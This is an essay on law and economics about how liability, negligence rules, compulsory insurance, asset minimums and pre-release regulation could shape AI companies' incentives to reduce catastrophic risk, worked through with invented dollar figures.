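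Suppose a company worth $1tn is about to release a system with a 1% chance of causing $10tn of harm. The expected harm is $100bn. The company can lose at most $1tn, so its own expected loss is $10bn. Even if a court were certain to hold it responsible, liability would give the company reason to spend at most $10bn on removing the risk, a tenth of what removing it is worth to society.

Real precautions usually remove only part of a risk. The table shows three invented ones, which the company would take in order.

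| Precaution | Cost | Chance of catastrophe, before and after | Expected harm prevented | Company's expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $1bn | 1% to 0.6% | $40bn | $4bn |
| Longer testing | $5bn | 0.6% to 0.2% | $40bn | $4bn |
| Rebuilt data centres | $25bn | 0.2% to 0.1% | $10bn | $1bn |

For society, monitoring and longer testing are both well worth the cost. The company also gains from monitoring, but longer testing would cost it $5bn and save it only $4bn. It therefore monitors but doesn't extend testing, which leaves expected harm at $60bn instead of $20bn.

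These figures are for strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes. Shavell shows that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If the law requires both monitoring and testing, the company can do both for $6bn and owe nothing. It would do the tests, because skipping them has an expected cost of $7bn, made up of $1bn for monitoring and $6bn for a 0.6% chance of losing $1tn. But if the tests cost $7bn, compliance would cost $8bn and the company would skip them, even though their benefit to society would still exceed their cost. The rule also requires a court to know what proper care is for a technology that may be only months old.

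Executives might also be cautious because they would presumably suffer in a catastrophe themselves, and that fear isn't limited by the company's assets. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why it may still fail to restrain them. Suppose the first company to release a system gains $200bn, and a catastrophe would cost every company $1tn. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% whichever company goes first, a company expects to lose $300bn by releasing first ($500bn less the $200bn prize) and $500bn by letting a rival go first. It therefore releases the system even though it expects a loss. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, releasing is still better by $200bn. Greater danger makes both choices worse by the same amount, so it never gives a company a reason to wait.

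That conclusion assumes that waiting changes nothing. If a rival would also wait, or would use the time to make its system safer, fear of the catastrophe is a reason to hold back. In another model, by Fudenberg and Koh and described by Gan, two firms share the risk of disaster, and a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. These models concern AI far more dangerous than any that companies have released, so the cases can't show which is right. Liability does treat racing and waiting differently, because the company that causes the harm pays and its rival doesn't, though that company can't pay more than its assets.

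Compulsory insurance is one way round that limit. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is $1,000. A policy covering $500,000 would cost them $5,000 at a fair price. If the insurer can see how careful they are, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the premium by $500, whereas without insurance it would lower their expected liability by only $100. Full cover for the $1tn company would cost $100bn, and monitoring and testing together would reduce that by $80bn, so the company would be willing to spend $6bn on them.

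The company wouldn't buy this insurance by choice, since nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues for requiring the leading AI companies to insure against catastrophes, so that insurers enforce minimum safety measures. It adds that the results would depend heavily on the liability rules and the design of the requirement.

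Insurance can also make matters worse. If the insurer can't observe precautions, the premium stays the same however careless the company is, and the insurer pays for the damage. Shavell notes that an insurer can more easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device than whether it trains its operators well. An AI company's insurer could probably confirm that monitoring software was running, but it would find it harder to tell whether staff would stop a profitable training run when the software raised an alarm. Unless the insurer had the $10tn needed to honour the policy, it would also have the same reason as the company to disregard the worst outcomes.

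A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they build dangerous systems. Shavell shows that the best minimum is lower than the possible harm, because a higher one excludes firms whose work would do more good than harm. A $10tn minimum would exclude the company in the example however careful it was, and a lower one would favour the largest companies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a very powerful company could "take down civilization with it" before going out of business, and they recommend preventing so much power from collecting in one place. Favouring the largest companies would conflict with that advice.

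Rules that apply before release don't depend on what a company can pay afterwards. A regulator could forbid the release until the company had done the monitoring and the longer tests. Shavell also mentions criminal liability, which could deter managers who fear prison more than bankruptcy. But a company that obeys safety rules doesn't pay for the risk that remains, so it may still take on projects that aren't worth the danger. The regulator also has to know which precautions work. For a catastrophe that has never happened, much of that knowledge would have to come from smaller failures in earlier systems, if companies had investigated them and shared what they found.
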